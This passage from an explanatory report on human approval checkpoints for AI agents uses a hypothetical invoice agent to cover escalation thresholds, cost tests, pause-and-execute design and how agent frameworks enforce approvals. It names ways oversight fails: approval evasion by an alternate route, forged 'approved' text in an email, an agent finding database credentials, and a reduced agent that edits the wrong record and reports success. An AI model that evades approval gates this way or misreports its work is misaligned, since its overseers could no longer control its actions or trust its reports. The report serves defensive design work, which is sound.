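The three conditions are joined by "or", so high confidence does not override the other two. An overconfident agent still needs approval before an irreversible action. Fixed rules can handle the cost and irreversibility triggers, but the confidence trigger is dispositional because it depends on the model's self-reported confidence.

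That report is not very reliable at present. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three coding models 100 software tasks and had a second copy of each model estimate whether the finished work was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted success 73% of the time but succeeded 35% of the time. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

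An operator could correct consistent overconfidence by raising the threshold. But the estimates also barely separated good work from bad, which is harder to fix. Given one success and one failure, the models would have rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An operator who sent work to a person whenever confidence fell below 70% would have missed 72% of the failures. Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced that share to 45%, but for GPT-5.2 Codex the instruction lowered confidence in both good and bad work.

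Newer models have replaced all three, and training can improve the signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a simulated household task. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent became good at recognising which tasks it would fail, but still had trouble telling failed attempts from successful ones at the same task. An agent processing invoices might therefore give a useful warning about illegible scans but miss the one forgery among fifty similar bills.

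Models also differ in how uncertain a prediction must be before they escalate it. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let them act on it or escalate. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini were equally likely to act or escalate when accuracy was about 55%. GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%, and two models would have escalated more often than not even at 100%. Replacing one model with another may therefore change how many actions reach a company's reviewers, even if its rules stay the same.

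After training on worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B weighed the downsides correctly in almost every case, including on a type of task it had not trained on. But someone still had to supply the accuracy figure, and without it the model's score dropped from 100% to about 84%. Ordinary software can do the arithmetic just as well, but it also lacks a trustworthy estimate of the chance of error.

IMDA suggests stopping behaviour that is far from normal, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. This trigger does not depend on the model's self-assessment. For the invoice agent, software could hold any bill at least three times the supplier's usual amount. A forger who knows the usual amount would get past this check, so it too works best as an addition to fixed rules.

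### A cost test

Roitman's rule would hold every payment the invoice agent makes for approval, because a payment is hard to reverse whether it is for €20 or €20,000. Whether that is sensible depends on how much delay and work each pause adds and how much harm it prevents.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a threshold from the cost of a mistake, *L*, and the cost of a review, *r*. An agent whose confidence *q* is accurate should escalate whenever *q* is below 1 − *r*/*L*. Equivalently, it should escalate when *p* × *L* exceeds *r*, where *p* = 1 − *q* is the chance that the action is wrong. Their formula assumes that the reviewer is always right and that waiting costs nothing. Neither holds for a busy clerk, so the test also needs a catch rate *c* and a cost of delay *d*.

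Without a checkpoint, the expected loss on each action is *pL*. With one, the reviewer misses a share 1 − *c* of the wrong actions, so the expected cost is *p*(1 − *c*)*L* + *r* + *d*. The checkpoint pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *d*.

Suppose 0.5% of the invoice agent's proposals are wrong, and review and delay together cost €10 per action. The table shows the expected loss that a checkpoint prevents if reviewers catch 60% of the wrong proposals, and if they catch 13.6%, a figure from research on how often reviewers catch dangerous actions.

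| Action (invented example) | Loss if wrong | Prevented at 60% | Prevented at 13.6% | Catch rate needed to cover €10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of bank details | €40,000 | €120 | €27.20 | 5% |
| Large payment | €8,000 | €24 | €5.44 | 25% |
| Small payment | €200 | €0.60 | €0.14 | Impossible |

With the better reviewer, the checkpoint is worth its cost for both changes of bank details and large payments. With the worse reviewer, it is no longer worth its cost for large payments. Checking a change of bank details is worthwhile with almost any reviewer who is at least somewhat attentive. Small payments are never worth checking, because the expected loss is only €1 each and even a perfect reviewer costs €10.

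Reviewers also refuse good actions. If *f* is the chance of refusing a correct action and *g* is the cost of doing so, the test becomes

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *g*.

Suppose the clerk wrongly refuses one good action in 20, and each refusal costs €300 in late fees and calls to apologize. That adds about €15 to the cost of every review, bringing it to roughly €25. The checkpoint on large payments now costs slightly more than the €24 in losses it prevents, even at the 60% catch rate. The checkpoint on bank details still saves more than it costs at both catch rates.

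The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. The agent proposes one change of bank details a day, so an error rate of 0.5% means about one bad change in 200 working days. A company would need years of its own records to tell 0.5% from 0.05%, and at 0.05% the checkpoint on bank details would prevent only €12 of expected loss per review, even at the higher catch rate. The error rate also depends on which payments are reviewed. Once a fraudster learns that nobody checks payments under €5,000, forged invoices for €4,900 become more likely, and both *p* and *L* rise for the group that looked safest. Reviewing a random sample of small payments would help deter this fraud and cost much less than reviewing them all.

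*L* should include losses to other people, such as a supplier who goes unpaid, or the test will favor saving the company money at their expense. An average also doesn't show the risk of ruin, so if one wrong action could bankrupt the company, its owners may reasonably pay for a checkpoint that fails the test.

### Five pauses a day, or a thousand

The same assumptions give a daily budget. In the table below, each review takes four minutes, the catch rate is 60%, and a wrong record edit costs as much as a wrong small payment. The last assumption is probably generous.

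| What the company stops (invented example) | Reviews per day | Reviewer time | Cost | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payments and bank details | 5 | 20 minutes | €50 | €216 |
| Everything except lookups | 100 | 6 hours 40 minutes | €1,000 | €273 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 66 hours 40 minutes | €10,000 | €273 |

Going from five reviews to 100 costs another €950 a day and prevents another €57 of losses. Going to 1,000 would occupy more than eight full-time clerks and prevent no further losses, since the extra 900 are all lookups. The table also overstates the benefit of longer queues by holding the catch rate at 60%, since a clerk is unlikely to be as alert on the ninetieth record edit of the day as on the fifth. At a catch rate of 13.6%, even the five reviews cost €50 and prevent only €48.96 of losses, so the company would do better to hold only the bank details for review.

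*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a separate budget from money and risk. It proposes that an organisation choose the plan with the highest expected value after subtracting weighted penalties for computing, expected failures and human attention. The organisation sets the weights as a matter of policy. A separate budget for attention seems right, because a company that can afford €10,000 may not be able to find eight people who know its suppliers.

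The share of actions that would have to wait varies widely between workloads. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, a policy of asking before any action in R2 to R4 would have paused about 22% of the 8,761 tool calls in harmless runs. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, 119 would have finished without interruption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. The replay also counted compensable actions, and it used simulated tasks such as banking and customer service. Almost half of Anthropic's calls came from software engineering, where people can test and revert most work. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and it couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

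*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a task's "reversibility ratio", which depends only on the tools available, so an operator can use it as a rough forecast before switching an agent on. If the ratio is near 22%, making more actions reversible, for example by saving a copy before every edit, may be a better investment than hiring reviewers.

### Approving the plan

A reviewer can also approve several actions at once by approving the agent's plan. If the invoice agent submits its 15 small payments as one list, a single €10 review covers them all, whereas reviewing them one at a time would cost €150. At a 60% catch rate, the single review prevents €9 of expected loss, so it nearly breaks even. This assumes that the clerk reads the fifteenth line as carefully as the first. Whether people refuse bad plans at all is a separate empirical question.

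A plan also shows the reviewer the purpose of the work, which a single step does not. IMDA points out that editing a plan may be better than accepting or rejecting it. Agents already tend to consult people at this level. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action.

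Approving a plan has a weakness, because the agent keeps getting new information afterward. It may open an invoice, find a note that the supplier has moved to a new bank, and propose a change that wasn't in the plan. Approval of "process today's invoices" would arguably cover that change, while approval of 15 named payments to 15 named accounts would not. The plan becomes a checkpoint on later actions only if software compares each tool call with what the person approved and holds any call that differs.

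Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, runs its payroll agent this way, according to IMDA. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues a digital credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The director makes just one decision a month, but a wrong salary could still get through if the total stays below the maximum.

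### What the Stanford study found

The most widely quoted evidence on how reviewing every output affects productivity comes from *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), published by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. It studied 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations, mainly through interviews with executives and project leaders. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI handled at least 80% of the work alone and people reviewed only exceptions or a sample, compared with 30% where a person approved every output before it took effect.

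Pereira and colleagues say that this gap partly reflects the choice of tasks, because companies tend to use escalation for high-volume work with recoverable mistakes and approval for regulated or high-stakes work. Their study does not show that the gap is due "almost entirely" to where the checkpoint sits, as a newsletter from TinyFish, a software vendor, claims. A company that moved its clinical notes from approval to escalation would have no reason to expect the gains of a customer support desk.

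The study's breakdown by function makes the simple reading harder to defend. Field service, which typically used approval, had an average gain of 80%, and clinical documentation, where doctors approve every note, had an average gain of 66%. Claims processing, which used escalation, gained 50%. The study also cites a contrary finding from McKinsey that 65% of companies that did well with AI had defined when a person must check its output, compared with 23% of the rest. This is also a correlation, and is no better as evidence of cause.

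The sample includes only successful systems. Each had to be live, in steady use for at least three months and delivering measurable value, so a company that removed its reviewers, lost a large sum and shut the agent down would not appear. The gains are mostly self-reported and cover productivity but not harm. Skipping a review saves time immediately, but the loss it would have prevented may not occur until a year later. To isolate the effect of the checkpoint, a company would have to randomly assign similar invoices to full approval or review by exception, then count undetected errors as well as the hours spent.

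One of the 51 cases involves a logistics company that receives more than 100,000 invoices a year. It cut the staff who handled them from seven to two, using a system with a reported accuracy of 85%. That system enters invoices into the accounts but does not pay them, so the figure does not apply directly to payments. But if 15% of the invented agent's small payments were wrong, a reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would prevent an average loss of €18 per payment. The checkpoint would then save more than it cost, which it clearly did not do at an error rate of 0.5%.

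### Is universal review disproportionate?

In *The red flag for AI?* (2026), Matt Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, makes a broader case against reviewing every decision in advance. He compares the practice to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He argues that speed is the chief benefit of AI, and that a human check before each decision slows AI to the reviewer's pace.

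Palmer supports human oversight but would drop the demand that review always come before a decision takes effect. He wants reviewers who have the authority to change outcomes, understand the system and think independently, but he would require these qualities of the oversight system as a whole. He thinks the distinctive danger of AI is one error repeated many times, and that testing, live monitoring and automatic "circuit breakers" control this better than having a person review every decision first. He would keep prior review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual.

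Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from its usage data, arguing that a rule requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The data show that users change how they supervise, but not that the new way is safer, and Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells Claude Code. Interrupting also suits software, which a programmer can test before release, better than it suits payments.

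The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, takes the opposite view in a resolution that Palmer quotes. It considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them.

This reply is hard to answer for irreversible harms. A circuit breaker trips only after an error. If it trips after three wrong payments of €200, the company has lost €600, which it can absorb. But if the first error is a change of bank details, the €40,000 may be gone before monitoring detects anything unusual. Testing can make such an error rarer, but it does not recover the money. The speed argument is also weaker here than for most of an agent's work, since a supplier whose bill is due in 30 days will not notice a four-hour wait.

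Palmer could accept all this, because he asks for oversight in proportion to risk and few actions are both high-stakes and irreversible. The disagreement is over decisions that look reversible to the organisation making them. If an agent wrongly stops a family's housing benefit and a clerk restores it with back payments six weeks later, the agency's records are correct again, but the family may already have lost its home.

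## Building the pause

A confirmation box is only a small part of what a company has to build to make changes of bank details wait for human approval. The software has to hold the exact action for hours, show a person what it will do, and then carry it out once or not at all.

### One change of bank details

Suppose that at 10:02 the hypothetical invoice agent reads an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. The company's records list this supplier as number 218, with an account ending in 4417. The email gives a new account ending in 9082. The change passes through nine states:

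1. Proposed. The model writes a request that names the tool, the supplier and the new account. If the model could write to the supplier database directly, the request and the change would be the same event, with nothing in between to hold.
2. Validated. Ordinary software checks that supplier 218 exists, that the account number has a valid form and that the agent may propose such a change. Without this step, malformed requests waste the reviewer's time.
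3. Frozen. The software makes a fixed copy of the request and computes its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the copy changes. Otherwise the clerk could approve the account ending in 9082 and the agent could then submit another one.
4. Stored. The software saves the frozen copy in a database and marks it as waiting. A request that exists only in a program's memory disappears when the program restarts. The agent may then propose it again, or the change may simply never happen.
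5. Shown. The reviewer's screen displays the frozen copy beside the current record, so that the old and new account numbers appear together. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary is approving a description, which may be wrong.
6. Decided. At 14:30 the clerk answers, and the software records who answered and when. The agent must have no way of submitting an answer itself. If the software looked for approval in the conversation, a line in the forged email saying "finance has approved this" might count.
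7. Checked again. Over four hours have passed. The supplier may have phoned to say that it never changed banks, or a colleague may have edited the record. Without a second check, the software applies the clerk's decision to facts that no longer hold.
8. Executed once. A separate program makes the change under a unique request number. Setting the same account number twice looks harmless, but suppose the company discovers the fraud after the first write and restores the old number. A late retry would put the fraudster's account back.
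9. Logged. The software records the proposal, the decision and the result. If money later goes missing, the company can then tell whether the agent, the clerk or a software fault was responsible.

### The sequence in pseudocode

Three short procedures cover all nine states:

```
propose(action)                      # receives the model's text
    require valid(action)
    id     = new request number
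    frozen = tool name and all arguments, in a standard form
    facts  = read the current supplier record
    save(id, frozen, facts, state = WAITING)
    show(reviewer, id, frozen, facts)

decide(id, person, answer)           # the agent cannot call this
    require state(id) = WAITING and person may decide
    log(id, person, answer)
    if answer = approve:
        approval = sign(id, fingerprint(frozen, facts), expiry)
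        save(id, approval, state = APPROVED)
    else:
        save(id, state = REFUSED)

execute(id)                          # runs apart from the model
    require approval is genuine, unexpired
            and matches id and fingerprint(frozen, facts)
    require the supplier record still equals facts
    log("about to run", id)
    switch state(id) from APPROVED to RUNNING, or stop
    key    = release_credential(approval)
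    result = run(frozen, key, request number = id)
    save(id, state = DONE, FAILED or UNKNOWN)
    log(id, result)
```

Each "require" stops the procedure if its condition fails, leaving the supplier's record unchanged. The next section covers refusals, escalation and requests that nobody answers. The approval is a digital signature, a code that only the decision program can produce but other programs can verify. A plain fingerprint would not be enough, because an attacker who could edit the stored request could also replace its fingerprint.

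The switch from APPROVED to RUNNING has to be an indivisible step in the database, so that if two copies of the execution program start at the same moment, only one can make the switch and the other stops. A gap of a few milliseconds remains between checking the supplier's record and writing to it. The database can close that gap by accepting the write only if the record's version number is still the one the clerk saw.

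Failing closed works only until the execution program sends the request to the database. If the connection drops after that, the program cannot tell whether the change took effect, so it has to mark the request UNKNOWN. It can then look up the request number in the database to find out. Sending the request again is safe only if the database ignores request numbers it has already processed.

### Keeping the key from the agent

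The pause is structural mainly because of the line that releases the credential. Suppose the agent's program holds the password to the supplier database and checks for an approval before using it. A bug in that program could skip the check, and so could an attacker who controlled it. If the password stays elsewhere until a valid approval arrives, a program that skips the check still can't get into the database.

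*A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues for this design. It contrasts policy engines whose advice application code might ignore with a layer that holds the decryption key, signing authority or release token an output needs to take effect. The post compares this to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web connections, but goes too far in claiming that the design makes trust unnecessary. A forged change of bank details can have a valid approval, just as a fraudster's website can have a valid HTTPS certificate. The company also has to trust whoever runs the layer that holds the keys. The post doesn't report any test of the design.

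Two working systems apply part of the idea. *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns plain-language questions into dashboards built from DataBrain, a company's data platform. The model proposes database queries, and separate software runs them once a person has approved. That software keeps DataBrain's credentials, and before starting the model's process it removes any setting whose name suggests a password, key or token. The filter checks names, so it could miss a secret stored under an ordinary name.

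Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, place a layer of software between a model and a business application that manages customer records. For every action the model may request, the application's developers write a "typed action contract" that states the inputs, the permission the user needs, the rules for validating the request and the application function that carries it out. The layer cannot access the database directly and must go through the application's own functions, which apply the same checks as when a person clicks a button.

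Both designs constrain the model far more than they constrain the operator. Sohail and Haider's layer has three switches that turn off permission filtering, validation and confirmation. They used these switches to create a comparison for their tests. With confirmation off, the software automatically approved each held workflow in under ten milliseconds. Anyone who can set that switch in a live system can remove the pause.

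### Making an approval fit one action

Wu and colleagues observe that a visible confirmation message is weaker than an approval that covers only one pending action with its exact arguments. Their software writes the tool's name and arguments in a standard form, so that a different order of fields makes no difference, and computes a fingerprint with SHA-256, a widely used function for this purpose. If *F* is that function, an approval for tool *t* with arguments *x* covers a later call to tool *t*′ with arguments *x*′ only if

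*F*(*t*′, *x*′) = *F*(*t*, *x*).

Changing one digit of an account number would change the fingerprint and void the approval. The software leaves out any field that could imitate a confirmation, so a model can add "confirmed: true" to its request without effect. Each approval expires after one call, whether the call succeeds or fails.

In one of the ordinary test tasks, a person approved a query that failed because it had the wrong table name. The agent corrected the name, but this changed the query's fingerprint, so the rule required a second approval. Even a small repair needs new approval because the software can't distinguish harmless repairs from harmful ones.

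Strict matching can also lead to more approval requests. In another task, the agent built a dashboard with an interactive filter, and a person approved a trial run against live data. The trial succeeded, but instead of finishing, the agent rebuilt the dashboard, which voided the result and required another approval. It repeated this until it reached its 30-step limit, after about an hour and three approved trials. Under strict matching, an agent that keeps rebuilding work that has already passed its trial could therefore contribute to approval fatigue.

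Sohail and Haider tie a pending approval to one chat, so a "yes" in one conversation cannot release an action in another. This is a looser match than tying the approval to a fingerprint of the action's arguments. *Beyond Autonomy* is inconsistent about whether a changed action needs a new review. Its text requires one when its agent framework, AgentRunner, repairs a failed high-risk action and changes the action's content. But its published algorithm sends the repaired plan to the ToolGateway without returning it to the "Critic", the model that reviews plans. An implementation that followed the algorithm literally would skip the second review, though the gateway's own checks would still apply.

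### Waiting and checking again

If an agent may wait several hours for approval, its task must be saved in storage that survives when the program stops. AgentRunner rebuilds an interrupted task entirely from its saved record. Wu and colleagues' software writes each update to a temporary file, then replaces the old file with it in a single step, so a crash partway through leaves the old file intact. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers an approval step that can stay open for months without keeping the agent running.

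The harder problem is that the facts behind a request can change between approval and execution. A matching fingerprint proves only that the request is the same. Suppose a clerk approves "pay €3,200 to supplier 218", and somebody changes that supplier's bank details before the payment runs. The tool and arguments still match, but the money goes to a different account. The pseudocode avoids this by adding the facts the clerk saw to the fingerprint and comparing them with the current record before execution.

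Permissions can change too. Early versions of Sohail and Haider's layer determined a user's permissions only at the start of a session, so they missed later role changes. The deployed version recalculates permissions when the context changes and checks them again immediately before execution. This is evidence that the problem occurs in practice, though neither Sohail and Haider nor Wu and colleagues counted how often a second check stopped an action that a person had already approved.

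Retries need similar care. When a connection fails, Wu and colleagues' software tries a metadata lookup, such as a search for the right table, up to three times. It never automatically repeats an approved query, because the first attempt may have run even though no answer came back. AgentRunner gives each request a key tied to its task, and its gateway rejects duplicates. For the invoice agent, a unique request number seems better than a ban on retries, because with a ban, a clerk would have to investigate by hand after a dropped connection.

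Wu and colleagues let an action continue if the audit log fails, but stop it if the approval check fails or the task's state can't be saved. That is reasonable for their system, which allows only queries that read data. For a change of bank details, it is safer to write the first log entry before execution and to stop if that write fails, as in the pseudocode.

### What the published tests cover

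Wu and colleagues deliberately caused ten faults, and their software responded as specified each time. In the three tests of approval, the software paused before a query, a trial run and a preview, and it required new approval when the arguments changed. In another test, it blocked the run when it could not save its state. These tests check the right properties directly, but they were few, one researcher both built and evaluated the system, and none of the approved queries could alter a record.

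*Beyond Autonomy* evaluates AgentRunner on 537 business tasks collected over four weeks, which gives much more data but a less direct test. Its main safety measure is the rate of high-risk operations that ran without review, which was 0.5% for the full framework and 12.8% for a single agent with no safeguards. The framework completed 88.9% of tasks and the single agent 62.4%. The paper describes the 12.8% as roughly one in eight high-risk operations, but an agent with no reviewer would leave all of them unreviewed, so the figure is more likely a share of all tasks.

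Removing only the Critic raised the rate from 0.5% to 6.3%, even with the ToolGateway still in place. The gateway holds a tool call when a risk assessment flags it, and much of that flagging evidently came from the Critic. A model also assigns each task a level of scrutiny, and it initially chose the wrong level for about 3.4% of tasks. The hold itself may be structural, but in AgentRunner it depends partly on a model's judgement of what to hold.

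*Beyond Autonomy* also asserts that bypassing the gateway is "architecturally impossible". It reports no attempt to bypass the gateway and no test of restarting the system during a wait, and it leaves formal verification (a mathematical proof that software meets its specification) to future work. The claim may be true of the deployed system, but the 0.5% figure does not establish it. For example, a program with its own database password could reach the database without going through the gateway.

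Sohail and Haider used 25 tasks and the small model GPT-4o-mini to compare their complete system with a version without permission filtering, validation or confirmation.

| Result | All safeguards on | Three safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous requests that led to a question | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Multi-step workflows held for confirmation | 6 of 6 | 0 |

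Both unsafe changes affected the wrong customer. In one test, a user asked the agent to update John's phone number, and the records contained three Johns. The complete system listed all three and asked which one the user meant. The reduced version updated the wrong one and reported success. The application's security checks could not catch this, because the user had permission to edit any of the three and the new data was valid. An invoice agent could similarly confuse two suppliers with similar names.

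The safeguards also helped the agent finish its work. When a request lacked an email address and a phone number, the complete system named the missing fields, and the agent asked the user for them. The reduced version returned only a general error, so the agent guessed values and succeeded on its third attempt. The reduced version had three safeguards turned off, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from human confirmation.

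Sohail and Haider ran each task once in each version. They argue that one run is enough for checks written in code, which they call "architectural invariants", because repeating the test would give the same result. That is true of the same request on the same path, but it doesn't rule out a second path or an input that the developers failed to consider. Their results show why testing matters, since they predicted that validation would intercept nearly all the incomplete requests aimed at it, and it intercepted two of four. The other two caused no harm.

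### What the agent frameworks enforce

Most companies will start from an existing agent framework rather than build all this themselves. The widely used frameworks each supply different parts of the pause, according to their documentation as of late 2026.

LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, lets a developer call a function named interrupt() anywhere in a workflow. When the program reaches that call, LangGraph saves the workflow's state and waits indefinitely for an answer. The developer has to supply the storage, and the saved state survives a restart only if that storage is durable, such as a database.

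When a LangGraph workflow resumes, it reruns the current step from the beginning, not from the line where it stopped. If that step emails the supplier and then pauses for approval, the supplier receives the email twice. LangChain advises developers to put actions with side effects after the pause, make any earlier ones safe to repeat, and recheck prices, stock or policy after a long wait. LangGraph also matches answers to pauses by their order within a step. If the code skips a pause on the second run, LangGraph could apply a "yes" meant for one question to another.

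A common programming habit can remove the pause. LangGraph pauses a workflow by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. If the developer has wrapped the code in a handler that catches every exception and carries on, the handler will catch this one too, and the workflow will not pause. The pause is therefore a structural control on the model only if the developer has placed it correctly.

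The Agents SDK, OpenAI's kit for building agents, attaches approval requirements to tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, when an agent calls a tool that needs approval, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call. The application can save the run, collect a decision and resume later. The same interruption appears when the tool belongs to an agent working under another agent. The JavaScript version of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* says the decision is then handled in the outer run.

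An ordinary approval covers only one call, which the kit identifies by a number. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python describes an "always approve" option, which lets later calls to the same tool run without further approval. For long waits, the guide recommends storing a version marker with the saved run, because the tools or prompts may have changed by the time someone answers.

Developers can also write a function that decides which calls need approval. In the Python guide's example, an email needs approval if its subject line contains the word "refund". The model writes the subject line, so an email with the subject "Your money back" would go out without review. An invoice agent's rule should depend on something the model cannot rephrase, such as the name of the tool that changes bank details.

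The kit leaves the approval decision to the application. The shortest approval example in the *Guardrails* guide prints a notice that approval is required, then approves the call on the next line. The example demonstrates the mechanism, but a developer who copied it would have a checkpoint with no reviewer. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends blocking the action if a review times out, which developers have to implement themselves. OpenAI also warns that checks on an agent's overall input and output do not cover every tool call, and recommends placing validation next to the tool that causes the effect.

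Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a similar kit, sends each tool call through six steps: custom checks known as hooks, deny rules, ask rules, the permission mode, allow rules, and finally a function that asks the user. If an allow rule or a permissive mode has already approved a call, that function never runs, and Anthropic warns that any permission checks placed in it are "silently bypassed." The TypeScript version issues a warning about two common setups that cause this, but does not detect allow rules in settings files.

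Hooks and deny rules are stronger because they can block a call even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. An ask rule still sends the call to the user in that mode. By default, the kit denies any call that needs approval and has not received it. A rule against editing a folder stops Claude's own file tools and some shell commands, but a script that Claude runs can still write there unless the operating system prevents it.

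The Claude kit can wait indefinitely for a user's answer. If the program cannot stay running that long, Anthropic recommends a hook that defers the decision, so that the program can exit and later resume from the saved session. The function that asks the user can also change a tool's input before the tool runs. If a clerk corrects an account number this way, the company should log both the agent's request and the corrected version, so that the log shows what the agent proposed.

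The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, states that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny tool calls. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a product can follow the specification without ever asking a person to approve a call. The specification does require servers, the programs that provide the tools, to validate inputs and control access.

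Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools can carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", which software could use to decide what needs approval. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive and unsafe to repeat (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). Those defaults are sensible, but the tool's provider writes the labels, and a malicious provider could mark a deletion tool as read-only. Under the specification, applications are to distrust the labels unless they trust the server.

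A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation, and the application then resends the call with that input. Before the July revision, the connection had to stay open while the server waited for the input, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. The resent call includes the arguments, so a server that uses this exchange for approval should check that they match the ones the person saw.

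| Framework | What it enforces | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Saves the workflow and waits when the program reaches the pause | Place the pause correctly, supply durable storage, prevent repeated effects, check the facts again |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Holds calls to marked tools until a decision arrives | Choose the tools, store the run, verify the reviewer, handle timeouts |
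| Claude Agent SDK | Applies deny rules and blocking hooks even when prompts are off | Put the check in the right step, arrange long waits, restrict scripts through the operating system |
| Model Context Protocol | Requires servers to validate inputs and control access, but makes human approval optional | Build the approval step |

None of these approval features keeps the supplier database's password away from the agent's program. If the agent can also run shell commands on the same machine, it may be able to find the password and change the record without calling the tool that has the checkpoint. A company can avoid this by putting its gate in a separate service in front of the database. It would then need to build the gate only once, and changing frameworks later would not remove it.

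## Approval, refusal, override and escalation

A clerk reviewing the hypothetical change of bank details for supplier 218 needs more choices than yes or no. The email requesting the change may be genuine but contain a mistyped account number, or the decision may belong to the finance director. Each possible answer affects the waiting action differently.

| Decision | Effect on the waiting action | Invented example |
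|---|---|---|
| Approve once | It runs once, exactly as shown | The account changes to the one ending in 9082 |
| Approve a class | It runs, and later actions like it run without asking | Later changes for this supplier also go through |
| Amend and approve | An edited version runs instead | The account changes to a number the supplier gave by phone |
| Refuse with a reason | It never runs, and the agent receives the reason | The account ending in 4417 stays |
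| Return for more information | It stays on hold until an answer arrives | A colleague phones the supplier |
| Escalate | It stays on hold while someone else decides | The finance director receives the request |

Ready-made tools cover only part of this list. LangChain's approval component lets a person approve an action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer a question from the agent, but developers have to add escalation themselves. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives whoever receives an escalated request options besides approval and refusal. One is to "narrow" the agent's permissions and let it continue. The finance director could, for example, accept the new account but bar the agent from paying into it for ten days.

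An action that a reviewer has edited needs fresh checks, because people also make mistakes, such as mistyping an account number. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into agent software, sends any edited action back through all the checks that come before execution. But if the reviewer changed an account number, nobody else has read the new one, so edited bank details should go to another person.

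### What a refusal rules out

A refusal stops one request, but the agent may reach the same result by another route. If it can't change supplier 218's account, it could create a new supplier with a similar name and the fraudster's account. The *Five-Plane* paper calls this approval evasion and traces it to rules that name a particular action. It instead requires approval for the underlying capability, in this case the power to direct money to a new account, so both routes would lead to the same checkpoint.

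OpenAI's agent kit lets a reviewer send the model a message with a refusal. A message such as "this supplier has not changed banks" may well help, but it is only a dispositional control. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends that tools let people distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. The kit's "always reject" option does this crudely, because it blocks a tool for the rest of the run and so also prevents legitimate changes for other suppliers.

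A more useful refusal would block any new account for supplier 218 until a person lifts the block. It would also prevent the agent from asking again and again until somebody approves, as the agents in Palumbo and colleagues' drug-label experiment could do.

### "Approve all like this"

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common form of approval in products is a yes-or-no choice with an option to remember the answer. A clerk who clicks "approve all like this" approves both the action on the screen and similar actions that nobody has proposed yet. Each remembered "yes" adds to what the agent may do without asking, and later clicks don't remove any of these permissions.

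The difficulty is deciding which later actions are "like" the approved one. After the clerk approves a €300 payment to supplier 218, the permission could cover every payment, every payment to that supplier, or only payments of up to €300 to the supplier's present account. Only the last would stop a payment to a new account after a forged change of bank details. The permission is broad in Strands Agents, another kit for building agents. According to its *Human in the Loop* guide, a reviewer who answers "trust" approves every call to the same tool for the rest of the session, although developers can name tools that need approval every time.

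Roitman suggests that software could also learn these permissions from behaviour, so that a user who always approves web searches stops being asked about them. That seems fine for web searches, but it is risky for payments because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out. A clerk who approves payments without reading them would teach the software to stop asking about them.

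A safer permission states its limits. The clerk might allow payments to supplier 218 at the account ending in 4417, up to €500 each and €2,000 in total, for the next 30 days. The permission would end if the account changed. The total limits the loss to €2,000 even if every payment is wrong, and the expiry date makes somebody reconsider a forgotten permission. The clerk also needs a list of live permissions and a way to cancel them.

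The company has to decide what happens when a temporary permission expires. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that can allow an action, deny it or send it for approval, and that denies anything no rule covers. Under this design, the engine denies the action once the permission expires, unless another rule requires approval for it. When rules of equal priority conflict, denial overrides approval and approval overrides permission, so the temporary permission would need a higher priority than the approval rule to have any effect.

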